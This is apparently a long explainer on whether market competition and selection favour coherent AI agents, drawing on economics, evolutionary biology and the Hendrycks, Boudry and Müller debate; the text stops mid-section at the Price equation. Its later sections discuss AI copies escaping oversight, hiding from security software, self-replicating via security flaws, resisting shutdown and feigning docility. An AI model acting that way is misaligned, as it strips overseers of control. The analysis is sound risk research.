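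A dealer can try to exploit the gap. The woman swaps the egg for the album, then swaps the album and a dollar for the egg. She doesn't mind either swap, but she ends up a dollar poorer. She didn't prefer the second swap to keeping the album, though, so she could have refused it without giving up anything she wanted more. Thornley proposes that an agent that has turned down an option should never later choose anything it likes less than that option. The woman turned down the egg when she took the album, so under this rule she can't accept the egg minus a dollar. He shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backward from later choices to earlier ones. The rule protects the agent from every pump of this kind while leaving the gaps in place.

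Shah replied with a theorem that if an agent puts a price on every possible swap, and no series of swaps can drain it of money, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that having non-circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. By the end they agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether other people had got it wrong.

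Other critics objected that real agents seldom know which trades are coming. Suppose an agent has a mushroom pizza, has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, and declines to swap. If it had taken the anchovy, someone would have offered it pepperoni, which it likes better than mushroom. The agent hasn't lost money, but it has missed an improvement that a rival might have got. Thornley answers that the agent can weigh the trades it thinks are possible by their probability, and that failing to prepare for a trade it had no reason to expect is like failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

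The critics' better point is that a designer, or a long process of selection, could fill the gap with whichever habit usually pays. Thornley shows that this works only if the environment is lopsided. Suppose that taking A is the mistake half the time and taking B is the mistake the other half, and that the agent takes A with probability p. Its chance of a mistake is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. If A is the mistake 60 percent of the time, an agent that always takes B is wrong only 40 percent of the time, and it has an advantage over one that picks at random. So competition could fill some gaps, but only where one kind of opportunity is more common than the other.

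Thornley's rule also requires memory. An agent that starts each conversation without notes doesn't know what it turned down in earlier ones, so a dealer could make the first swap in one conversation and the second in another. A deployer could prevent this by keeping a list of past trades, which is much easier than giving the agent complete preferences.

### Who runs the pump

Economists have used money pumps to argue that inconsistent people can't matter much in an economy. Laibson's lecture slides *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018) give two versions of the argument. In the first, inconsistent people accept trades that bankrupt them. In the second, such trades are rare in practice, so the preferences that would lead to them must be rare too. The first version is a selection argument, and it assumes that someone is there to offer the trades and keep the profit.

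Laibson's simplest counterexample is a man who believes that eating an apple will save his life. He would pay $10 million for one, but his mistake costs him nothing because the shop sells apples to everyone at the same price. If he believes that only apples from one farm will save him, and the farmer knows this, the farmer can charge him a very high price.

A longer example concerns a man who lives for three days and has 3 units of food for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. On the first day he values a plan at

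ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts he eats on each day. He gives the second and third days equal weight and expects to go on doing so. But when the second day comes, he values what is left at ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, so he now wants to eat twice as much that day as on the last. The table shows what happens when he can trade with a single dealer, who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, and when dealers compete.

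| Food for days 1, 2 and 3 | One dealer | Competing dealers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single dealer leaves him with less food on each day and keeps about 0.33 of his 6 units (5 to 6 percent). Competing dealers have to give him fair prices, so he swaps food from the second day to the third, swaps it back, and loses nothing. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove more generally that, in a competitive market, consumers whose preferences change over time and who may be wrong about their own future behavior never make a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with.

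The theorem concerns people who change their minds from one day to the next, so it doesn't directly cover the commuter's circular preferences, but rival dealers would help her in a similar way. If making a swap costs a dealer 2 cents, competition should push the price toward 2 cents, and a full round would cost her about 6 cents instead of 3 dollars. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading has a cost, money pumps are plausible only for people who misjudge their own future behavior. The man in the table is one of them. He pays for two trades that return him to where he began, and he could have skipped both if he had known he would change his mind.

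Someone who is protected from money pumps can still end up with a bad result. If the man starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, competitive trade moves him to 3, 2 and 1. He still has 6 units in total, but the new split is worse by the standards he holds on each of the three days. Competition for resources wouldn't select against him for this, because he hasn't lost any. He does have less left after the first day than a patient rival would, but so would someone with impatient but consistent preferences.

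Competition among sellers also fails when part of the price is hidden. Laibson found that a $29.99 printer would need about $2,400 of ink over four years of ordinary use. In one survey, only 3 percent of buyers said they had known the cost of ink per page when they bought their printer. In an eBay experiment, sellers received an average of $7.54 with free shipping and $10.14 in total when they charged $3.99 for shipping. Bidders who counted shipping as part of the price would have paid the same total either way.

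In a model by Laibson and Xavier Gabaix, an honest competitor can't win these customers. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 to run, half of customers carelessly incur $40 in fees, and the other half avoid the fees with a little effort. Banks compete until they just break even, so they charge $80 for the account. Careless customers pay $120 and careful ones pay $80. An honest bank that charges $100 with no fees can explain the fees to careless customers, but once they understand, they are better off staying with their current bank and avoiding the fees. This example matters more for selection than the printer does, because it gives careful buyers a steady advantage over careless ones even in a market with many sellers.

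If buyers instead misjudge products by random amounts that follow a bell curve, sellers can charge a markup in proportion to the size of the errors, and adding sellers reduces it only slowly. Laibson calculates that increasing the number of sellers from ten to a million would still leave about a third of the markup. But buyers who make no errors pay the same posted price as everyone else, so better judgment helps a buyer choose better products without lowering the price of any given one.

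### People who lost money

In the 1960s psychologists discovered *preference reversal*, an inconsistency that a trader can exploit fairly easily. They offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one early interview, an experimenter sold a participant the riskier bet for 550 points, exchanged it for the safer one, and bought that back for 401. This left the experimenter 149 points ahead, and the participant could see that the experimenter might repeat the trades indefinitely. Even then, the participant wanted to think a lot more before changing any answers.

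Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, systematically put people whose answers were inconsistent through cycles of trades that lost them money. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that these people quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and that they avoided the same trap with new pairs of bets. In later experiments by other researchers, people learned similarly from purely hypothetical money pumps, though the main effect was that they put lower prices on the risky bet.

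Loomes and colleagues doubt that this happens much outside the laboratory, where people meet such obvious money pumps mainly in confidence tricks. They ran repeated markets in which nobody exploited individual traders. The gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to sell it shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not become less common.

Loomes and colleagues tested the hypothesis that people in a repeated market correct the errors that cost them money. Even if they do, many errors cost nothing. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, a woman might bid $14 for something worth $10 to her. If the highest other bid is $8, she wins, pays $8, and is $2 better off, just as she would have been had she bid $10. If the highest other bid is $20, she loses the auction and pays nothing. She loses money only if that bid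 is between $10 and $14, so her error can last a long time if bids seldom fall in that range. But the hypothesis also predicts that errors will fade among the traders whose bids set the price. The persistence of preference reversals made Loomes and colleagues doubt that repeated markets generally correct even those traders' errors.

AI agents differ from Chu and Chu's subjects in ways that could make them easier or harder to exploit. A model whose weights don't change between conversations won't learn from a loss unless someone saves a note or retrains it. A seller who finds a money pump that works on one copy can also try it on thousands of others. But once a developer writes a rule that stops the pump, every copy can have it the same day.

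### What an AI agent stands to lose

The biggest losses probably come from a system undoing its own work, not from trading with a dealer. Grace describes a company that cycles through three chief executives, one of whom expands into textiles while the next cuts everything outside the main business. A software agent can reverse itself in the same way. If it makes 100 changes to a program and 25 of them undo 25 earlier ones, only 50 useful changes remain, so each costs twice as much as it should. A rival that sticks to one design could charge half the price and still cover its costs. This kind of incoherence is expensive in any market where customers compare finished work and its price.

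How much an incoherent agent loses in trade depends on its trading partner. Losses could be large for an agent that deals repeatedly with one powerful supplier, especially if the supplier keeps records and the agent doesn't. The inconsistency that Ford and colleagues found in shopping models' hotel prices would come to as much as $90 on a $200 room, and a hotel that could choose how to ask might collect some of that. Their study had no seller trying to profit, so it shows only an opportunity for exploitation. That opportunity is much smaller if several comparable hotels post their prices, although hotels could still profit from fees that the agent overlooks.

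Rare circular preferences in a large model are also a minor danger because they probably occur mostly among options the model finds almost equally good, and it would pay very little to swap one for another. A shop with 100 products has 161,700 possible sets of three, so a dealer would have about 800 circles to exploit even if only half a percent of the sets were circular. Finding them could cost the dealer more than a money pump would bring in.

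Incoherence can also be harmless. An agent with incomplete preferences need not lose anything if it remembers what it has turned down, and a contradiction that affects only survey answers doesn't hurt a system in the market. Some habits that look inconsistent, such as probability matching (choosing each option in proportion to how often it succeeds), can even be an advantage.

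## When selection favors behavior that looks inconsistent

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. The best strategy is to guess heads on every toss, which is right 70 percent of the time. Many people instead guess heads on about 70 percent of the tosses and tails on the rest, which is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) showed that natural selection can favor this apparent mistake, called probability matching, over the behavior that gives each individual the best chance of success.

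### How a mixture can outgrow the best single action

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) restates the model in a form that covers AI systems. Every member of a lineage inherits the same probability f of taking action a, and otherwise takes action b. In each generation only one action succeeds, and it is the same one for every member. The successful action is a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. Members that took it leave m copies each, and the others leave none.

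In a large lineage, a share f of the members take a. The lineage therefore multiplies by mf when a pays and by m(1 − f) when b pays. Because growth compounds, what matters in the long run is the average logarithm of these factors:

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Raising f increases the second term at the rate p/f and decreases the third at the rate (1 − p)/(1 − f). The two rates are equal when f = p. Growth speeds up as f rises to p and slows down as f rises further, so a lineage grows fastest when it matches the probabilities.

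The table shows four lineages with m = 2 and p = 0.7. The last column shows what happens to 1,000 members over ten generations in which a succeeds seven times and b three times.

| Share taking a | Chance that a member's action pays | Average log growth | Members after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 58% | +0.082 | 2,277 |
| 0.9 | 66% | −0.071 | 490 |
| 1 | 70% | none (dies out) | 0 |

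The lineage that always takes a has the most successful individual members, but it dies out the first time a fails. Its expected size after ten generations is still the highest, at about 29,000. That average comes entirely from a 3 percent chance that a succeeds ten times in a row, which leaves over a million members.

A lineage can therefore lead for many generations and then die out. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, simulated animals that nest either in a valley, where they raise three young in sunshine and none in rain, or on a plateau, where they raise three in rain and none in sunshine. The sun shines in three quarters of generations. After 13 generations, the animals that always chose the valley numbered nearly 16 million, while those that chose it three quarters of the time, matching the probability of sunshine, numbered about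 31,000. Then it rained, and the animals that always chose the valley died out. By generation 25 there were 174 million probability matchers, 24 times as many as in the next largest group.

Biologists call this kind of diversification *bet-hedging*. A desert plant hedges if some of its seeds sprout after the first rain and others wait for a later year. Each generation has to renew the mixture. If seven tenths of a population always took a, three tenths always took b, and their offspring did the same, the population would die out as soon as each action had failed once.

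### What the result depends on

Matching is best only under fairly special conditions, the most important of which is that a single random draw applies to the whole lineage. If each member gets its own draw, about 70 percent of the members that take a succeed in every generation. A lineage that always takes a then grows by 40 percent a generation, compared with 16 percent for one that matches, so selection favors the consistent choice. Brennan and Lo think this difference between shared and separate risks explains why some populations look rational and others don't.

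Failure also has to be close to total for selection to favor a mix of actions. If a member that takes the wrong action leaves half a copy on average instead of none, the best share for a rises from 70 to 83 percent. If it leaves one copy, always taking a is best, even though the risk is still shared.

Finally, the members must be unable to predict which action will succeed next. If they always could, their lineage would double every generation, whereas the best mixture grows by about 9 percent. More capable systems may therefore have less reason to hedge, at least where better information is reasonably easy to get.

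### Copies that fail together

Copies of an AI model are more exposed to shared risk than most animals are. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that copies in a lineage share weights, data, hardware and infrastructure, so one failure, such as a shock to the energy supply or a coordinated shutdown, can affect all of them.

In the model, each copy either provides a service to people or puts everything it earns into replication. Providing the service reduces what a copy can put into replication by a fraction c. With probability q in each generation, a shock hits the whole lineage, and people choose which copies to restore. In the simplest case, people restore exactly the copies that were useful to them and give no other rewards, and the copies can't restore themselves. In the fastest-growing lineage, a share q/c of the copies is then helpful, or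 all of them if q is larger than c. If q is 5 percent and c is 10 percent, half the copies help. Two copies picked at random from that lineage would have an even chance of behaving differently, although they have the same weights and the same inherited policy.

It is unclear how much of this to expect in practice, because the answer depends heavily on how often such shocks occur, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they have no record of events from which to estimate that. If shocks occur in 0.1 percent of generations instead of 5 percent, the helpful share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent.

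Many shared failures also have no effect on which behavior spreads. A power cut stops careful and careless copies alike, and the company can restart them all from the saved weights. A shared failure rewards mixing only if it harms some behaviors more than others. For example, a change to a popular website might break every agent that fills in its forms one way but not the agents that use another.

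Mixing also fails if the copies don't act independently. Lo and Zhao work out the extreme case, in which all the copies in a lineage make the same choice in each generation. The growth rate is then a weighted average of the rates for the two pure strategies, so unless those rates are equal, one pure strategy beats every mixture. Copies that run the same weights on the same input, with no randomness in their output, would all make the same choice in this way. A developer can avoid this by letting the model choose partly at random or by giving copies different prompts.

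Selection can favor a mixture of behaviors or uniform behavior, depending on the rewards and risks. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies agents that must choose between finishing a task and observing a rule of conduct. If the environment rewards finishing the task in 80 percent of generations and observing the rule in 20 percent, a lineage does best when a fifth of its copies observe the rule. If people never reward breaking the rule, a lineage does best when every copy observes it. The paper also considers deployments that a single violation can end, where a mixture is dangerous. If each of 1,000 copies has a 1 percent chance of committing the violation, the chance that none of them does is less than 1 in 20,000. Companies that withdraw a model because of the worst thing any copy did would select for copies that reliably avoid it.

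### Cycles that bring in more food

Hedging makes members of a lineage differ from each other, but selection can also favor a single animal whose choices are circular, so that it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that this can happen when an option the animal doesn't take affects what it can expect later, for instance by insuring it against a run of bad luck.

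*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) reports a similar result for an animal that maximizes its rate of food gain. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (Huneman and Martens, 2017) works through a version with three foods. Food A provides 20 units of energy and takes 20 minutes to eat, B provides 8 units and takes 5 minutes, and C provides 18 units and takes 10 minutes. A and C vanish within a minute whether or not the animal chooses them. B stays available if it was there at the start, and foods missing at the start never appear. The table shows how much the animal can eat in 20 minutes.

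| Foods on offer | Energy from each first choice | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 20. B four times: 32 | B |
| B and C | B four times: 32. C, then B twice: 34 | C |
| A and C | A: 20. C, then nothing: 18 | A |
| A, B and C | A: 20. B four times: 32. C, then B twice: 34 | C |

The animal takes B over A, C over B, and A over C, which violates transitivity. It also switches from A to C when B is added to a choice between A and C, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It still gets the most food available in every row. A rival that always ranked C above B above A would get 18 units instead of 20 whenever only A and C were on offer. Any other fixed ranking also loses food in some row, so selection for food would remove the consistent animals.

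A dealer would find this cycle hard to exploit, because the animal gives up C for A only when it expects no more B. A dealer with B to sell would have to hide it before offering that trade.

The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives a human example of this problem. When a small property developer renovates one house at a time, a third house on the market can change which of two others is the better purchase. The same could be true of an AI agent choosing between paid jobs of different lengths. However, *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* points out that the animal in McNamara and colleagues' model violates the independence condition only when some choices may be unavailable later.

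Preference cycles observed in animals are weaker evidence than the models. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred one odor to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The researchers had to search for doses that produced a full cycle, and they trace such behavior to single sensory neurons, so it may be a side effect of how the worm's sense of smell works. By contrast, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male flies ranked a varied set of females transitively and that these choices helped them have more offspring.

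Selection may also preserve inconsistency when it is a side effect of something useful. Huneman and Martens discuss rules of thumb that take little time and effort and usually give the right answer. An animal with such a rule can beat one whose method never contradicts itself but takes more time and effort. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues found that people tend to discard information about whichever option looks worse at the moment. This makes some choices intransitive, but in their model it improves accuracy when noise in the brain corrupts the decision.

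### Whether a fuller description restores coherence

Both the hedging lineage and the foraging animal look coherent when described more fully. The lineage as a whole behaves like a gambler who divides her stake so that her wealth grows as fast as possible. If the lineage's utility is the logarithm of its size, the 70/30 split maximizes expected utility.

Huneman and Martens explain the animal's choices with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than stay at home. When the acquaintance offers him cocaine as well, he stays at home. He has learned something about the house from the second offer, so his choice doesn't reverse his earlier preference. Similarly, "C, then nothing" and "C, then B twice" are different meals, and a single ranking by total energy (34, 32, 20, 18) accounts for all four of the animal's choices. *State-Dependent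 Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* adds that an option's value also depends on the chooser's state, so an animal may rank the same foods differently when it is hungry.

A biologist can measure the energy in each food beforehand and use it to predict the animal's choice. We therefore don't have to invent a utility function afterward to fit the behavior, as we would to call a twitching robot a perfect maximizer.

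However, it does weaken the argument that competition selects for coherence as researchers usually measure it. A test that records only which of two options a system picked could score the successful forager below the transitive rival that gets less food. This doesn't justify every failure on such tests. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, for example, the extra portfolio was plainly worse and gave no information about future offers, so letting it affect a model's choice had no obvious benefit.

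Moving the coherence up to the lineage concedes more. A statement about the lineage doesn't tell us that any member pursues a goal consistently, and a customer or a safety researcher usually deals with members. Huneman and Martens make the same point about biology: treating selection itself as the rational agent doesn't help to determine when it produces rational organisms. (Whether a group of AI agents can be a unit of selection is a further question.)

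It is also hard to give each member a utility function that favors what is best for the lineage. Suppose a member can leave four copies for certain, or take a gamble with equal chances of leaving one copy or nine. If each member has its own draw, the gamble averages five copies per member, so the lineage should take it. If all members share one draw, the lineage multiplies by nine in some generations and by one in others. Over many generations, this is equivalent to tripling every time, so the lineage should take the certain four. Each member faces the same odds in both cases, so no utility function over its own number of copies can rank the gamble above the certain four in one case and below it in the other.

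Huneman and Martens, following the philosopher Samir Okasha, consider whether the behavior can be seen as consistent if members maximize their success relative to the rest of the population. But each member would then have to know how common the risky behavior was among the others, which is implausible for most animals. An AI agent could in principle look this up, but one that sees only its own task usually can't tell whether thousands of other copies face the same risk. The developer running all the copies is much better placed to know.

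## Who does the selecting among AI systems

Suppose a developer builds an AI agent that keeps the books for small businesses. Several rounds of selection determine which version does most of the bookkeeping, and the rounds favor different kinds of consistency.

Selection begins in training, when the developer scores the model's attempts at thousands of practice ledgers and adjusts its weights accordingly. This is selection only in a loose sense, because there is usually just one set of weights, and training keeps or discards ways of responding rather than whole systems. Training rewards the agent for balancing the same ledger correctly on every attempt and for reaching the end of a long one without losing its place. It doesn't directly reward agreement between tasks that the developer scores separately. If the agent lists a laptop as equipment in one ledger and as office supplies in another,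 both answers may earn full marks. But the same weights produce both answers, so a habit learned on one task often carries over to others.

The developer compares several trained candidates, releases one and drops the rest. It runs thousands of copies of the released model on its servers, and usually reuses the data and methods behind that model to build its successor. Because the developer is accountable to all its customers, it wants an agent that treats every customer as it treated the testers, and that accepts correction when it doesn't.

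Customers also select among AI systems, because new subscriptions increase the number of running copies of an agent and cancellations reduce it, even though the weights stay on the developer's disks. Each customer of a bookkeeping agent sees only her own books. A baker wants the agent to put her laptop in the same expense category in March and April, but she doesn't care where it puts her dentist's laptop.

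Finally, a copy of the agent might get onto unsupervised computers and start more copies there. Copies that found computing power and avoided deletion would survive, and the others would disappear, however good they were at bookkeeping. Consistency would matter only as far as it helped copies survive, and even a simple computer virus can survive very well.

Training, release decisions and purchases are all *breeder selection*, because people set the criteria and control the copying. The runaway copies undergo *open-environment selection*. Much of the dispute about AI and evolution is over whether breeder selection under heavy competition differs from open-environment selection.

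### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, bases his argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set for evolution by natural selection. Members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes. Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because armies, companies and private users need different things, and because a group of varied models makes fewer errors than a single model. The slides for his course, *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024), list copying, further training, the reuse of proven designs and datasets, and imitation as sources of resemblance between systems. People also adopt some systems more widely than others.

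Competition affects which AI systems companies and armies adopt. A company that hands its advertising to an AI system checks the results carefully at first. After a year without trouble, it checks less and asks for a new campaign instead of giving detailed instructions. Eventually it may give the system a bank account and the power to hire people. Rivals that keep people in charge are slower and more expensive, so they do the same or lose business. Armies face the same pressure from other armies. The systems that spread are therefore the ones that reach their goals with little human help.

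The last step in Hendrycks's argument concerns selfishness, which he defines as behavior that helps spread a system's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. An agent that breaks the law whenever the profit exceeds the likely fine has every option a law-abiding agent has, plus a few more, so it should generally earn more. Likewise, a system that a company can't easily switch off will tend to outlast one that it can. As such systems multiply and begin to design their successors, people lose control of what AI becomes.

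This definition of selfishness is broad enough to cover an AI system that takes over a task and puts someone out of work, even if the system has no concept of humans. Much of what Hendrycks predicts could therefore happen without any system having its own survival as a goal.

Lewontin's conditions can apply to any trait, including coherence. Hendrycks's appendix gives a stricter version, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait must help cause the difference in copying. Suppose developers copy large models because they answer factual questions better, and large models also happen to have fewer circular preferences. Coherence will become more common, but only as a side effect, because developers would copy a less coherent model just as often if it answered those questions equally well.

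The step about competition bears on coherence, because an agent whose work nobody checks for a month has to keep itself on task. The step about selfishness concerns the content of goals, since an agent that never breaks the law can be just as consistent as one that weighs fines against profits. A reader can therefore accept that competition favors autonomous agents and still deny that it favors selfish ones.

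Hendrycks also doesn't expect competition to produce the single-minded maximizer described in many older arguments about AI risk. He thinks a system obsessed with making paperclips would do badly among rivals without that obsession. This seems to be a reason to expect different goals rather than weaker coherence, since a system could be just as single-minded about spreading itself.

### Dogs, potatoes and airlines

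Hendrycks deliberately ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection. Developers choose which systems to copy, but competition leaves them little freedom, so in his view nearly all commercial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that "natural selection" changes meaning partway through this argument. Dog breeding also satisfies Lewontin's conditions, because dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have far more puppies than others. But breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. We should expect selfishness from blind selection, where nobody picks the parents.

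Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems do qualify, because GPT-4, for example, didn't produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself that competed with other models. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

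They also doubt that competition necessarily makes products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers care about safety. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. This comparison works best for failures that customers can see. Plane crashes make the news, but the baker may never discover that her agent has been misreporting her expenses.

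Engineers also understand aircraft much better than they understand AI models. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders managed for millennia without knowing anything about genes, though they admit that some results were unwelcome, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous. So people can still do the selecting among AI systems without knowing how the systems work, but they may get traits they didn't choose.

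Boudry and Friederich argue that deception can't explain how AI systems would become selfish. A clever system might pretend to be docile so that developers keep it, but in their view only an already selfish system would do this. For natural selection to explain the selfishness, systems would have to become slightly more selfish in each generation without developers noticing and selecting against the trait. They concede that deceptive AI could be catastrophic in other ways.

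Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if human control ended. They expect that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, and the copies varied and competed for many generations, the systems would develop animal-like drives and resist being switched off. They call such systems "feral", like domestic animals that breed in the wild again. Even then, they think, very intelligent systems might plan their own successors instead of relying on blind selection.

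### How close AI is to going feral

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments and control weakens. Unlike Hendrycks, they treat the two kinds of selection as fundamentally different, but they argue that AI is moving from the first toward the second.

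The researchers think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Breeding a cow for more milk doesn't help it escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system evade control. Evading control might not take much intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without being intelligent.

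Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unsupervised copies of an agent are running, and 100 of them hide from security software. Each sweep deletes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. The hidden copies make up about 0.5 percent of those left after one sweep, 20 percent after two, and 93 percent after three. Only 13 or 14 copies remain by then, but if they can multiply, nearly all their descendants will hide.

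AI systems might not have to depend on chance variation to gain useful traits. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares them to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, since a language model could look for the code it needed and add it. But selection need not favor coherence, since a copy might escape deletion simply because its file has an unusual name.

They also argue that control over copying is already scattered. Anyone can download and modify a model whose developer has published the weights. Even if the developer selected for docility, a social media platform might then select for versions that keep people scrolling, and a criminal for versions that get past filters.

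Boudry answered at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and PNAS published a condensed version in July. He points out that countless medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that their varied tastes made the crops diverge. He argues that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding, and that it makes all AI systems less likely to converge on a single selfish type. This seems right about selfishness, but varied tastes are less of an obstacle to coherence, because customers who want very different things from an agent may all want it to finish the job.

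Boudry also notes that chess programs now far outplay grandmasters and are no harder to control than before. This is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent may have access to a browser and a bank account.

He is more convincing about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues cite as a step toward open-ended evolution. The system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. This is breeding, even though people don't write the new versions, because people chose the problems and the scores largely determine which agents are used to produce new versions.

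In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding AI systems can go wrong even when people stay in charge. As systems become more complex, developers can judge them only by their behavior, and tests of behavior easily miss rare disasters. A test of 10,000 jobs has about a 1 percent chance of catching a disaster that an agent causes once in a million jobs. If a million customers each gave that agent one job a day, it would cause about one disaster a day.

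In a further response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says that dog breeders also judged only by appearance and behavior. But a developer can send the same faulty model to every customer at once, while a breeder's mistake affects one litter at a time.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting security flaws. In October, *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own* (Euronews, 2026) covered a leading developer's warning, although *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) called the threat less novel than it seems. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that copying alone isn't evolution. Most computer viruses multiply without varying, so selection can't favor some copies over others. If an escaped agent rewrote its own prompt and gave the new prompt to its copies, they would inherit a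 variation that selection could act on.

Escaped systems would also start with the traits their developers had given them. A reader of Boudry's essay remarked that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Similarly, the first generations of escaped systems would probably be about as coherent as the products they came from.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to tell when a system is close to evolving by itself. They would check five things:

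- whether the system can start new copies or instances without help;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in them;
- whether it has ways of changing what it passes on;
- whether rewards, market success or evasion favor some versions over others;
- whether it can reach browsers, cloud services or other outside systems.

The bookkeeping agent would meet all five conditions if it could rent a server, start a copy there with its own notes, rewrite those notes, and get more work when customers liked the results.

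Rana and Singh would also require developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories and modified models, and would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own. These are mostly yes-or-no limits, and Rana and Singh don't specify how much variation or inheritance is too much. But if developers also tested each recorded version for coherence, they could see whether differences in coherence pass from one generation to the next.

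### What a breeder would want

A developer that wants useful and correctable agents has good reason to select for coherence within a task, because even an obedient assistant is of little use if it keeps undoing its own work. Companion chatbots can be an exception, since people who pay for a chatbot's company may not notice that it contradicts itself, or may find it charming.

The developer wants the same conduct on every task, including honest figures and a willingness to accept correction. It has no obvious reason to want an agent that pursues one outcome through all its jobs. If the bookkeeping agent favored one of the town's bakeries, the other bakers would have good reason not to use it. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the models wrote no better for outcomes they preferred, which is good news for customers.

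Boudry expects AI systems bred by people to lack unified goals. He argues that evolved creatures have drives that persist in every situation and belong to a single self, whereas the goals people program into AI are narrow and depend on context. He quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who points out that developers select parameters, designs and training procedures, not whole systems that struggle to survive. Many AI products are also loose groups of specialized models that start up for one job and then stop. But Boudry describes a system that sits idle until someone asks it a question, which fits a chatbot better than an agent that runs in a loop for as long as its owner pays.

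As jobs get longer, a single job can also include what used to be several separate tasks. Hendrycks imagines companies giving agents instructions such as "find new ways to make money." Such an agent might renegotiate the rent, redesign a website and drop a supplier in the same week, all to serve that one goal. A customer who pays for a year of this work is paying for an agent that acts coherently across many tasks, although the goal is still the customer's. Competition could therefore push developers toward broadly coherent agents even if nobody wants an agent with goals of its own.

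An agent that pursues goals coherently may be harder to correct. Suppose a restaurant owner tells her agent in January to cut food waste, then decides in June that she would rather never run out of anything. Until June, she wanted the agent to persist when suppliers objected and cooks grumbled. Now she wants it to drop the goal as soon as she says so. One agent can do both if it consistently follows her current instructions, and its choices could still fit a single ranking of outcomes that takes those instructions into account.

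An agent that cared about waste for its own sake might behave exactly the same way until June. A developer that checks only whether agents finish their jobs couldn't tell the two apart and could easily copy the wrong one. To select for the correctable agent, the developer would have to include tests in which the customer changes her mind halfway through.

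## How fast selection could remove incoherent systems

Selection for coherence could take weeks or thousands of years. The time depends on how much incoherence puts a system at a disadvantage, how often new systems replace old ones, and whether there are enough independent lineages for a small advantage to outweigh luck. It also depends on whether incoherent systems stay incoherent until something replaces them.

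### The Price equation

Around 1970 George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory, found a general expression for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

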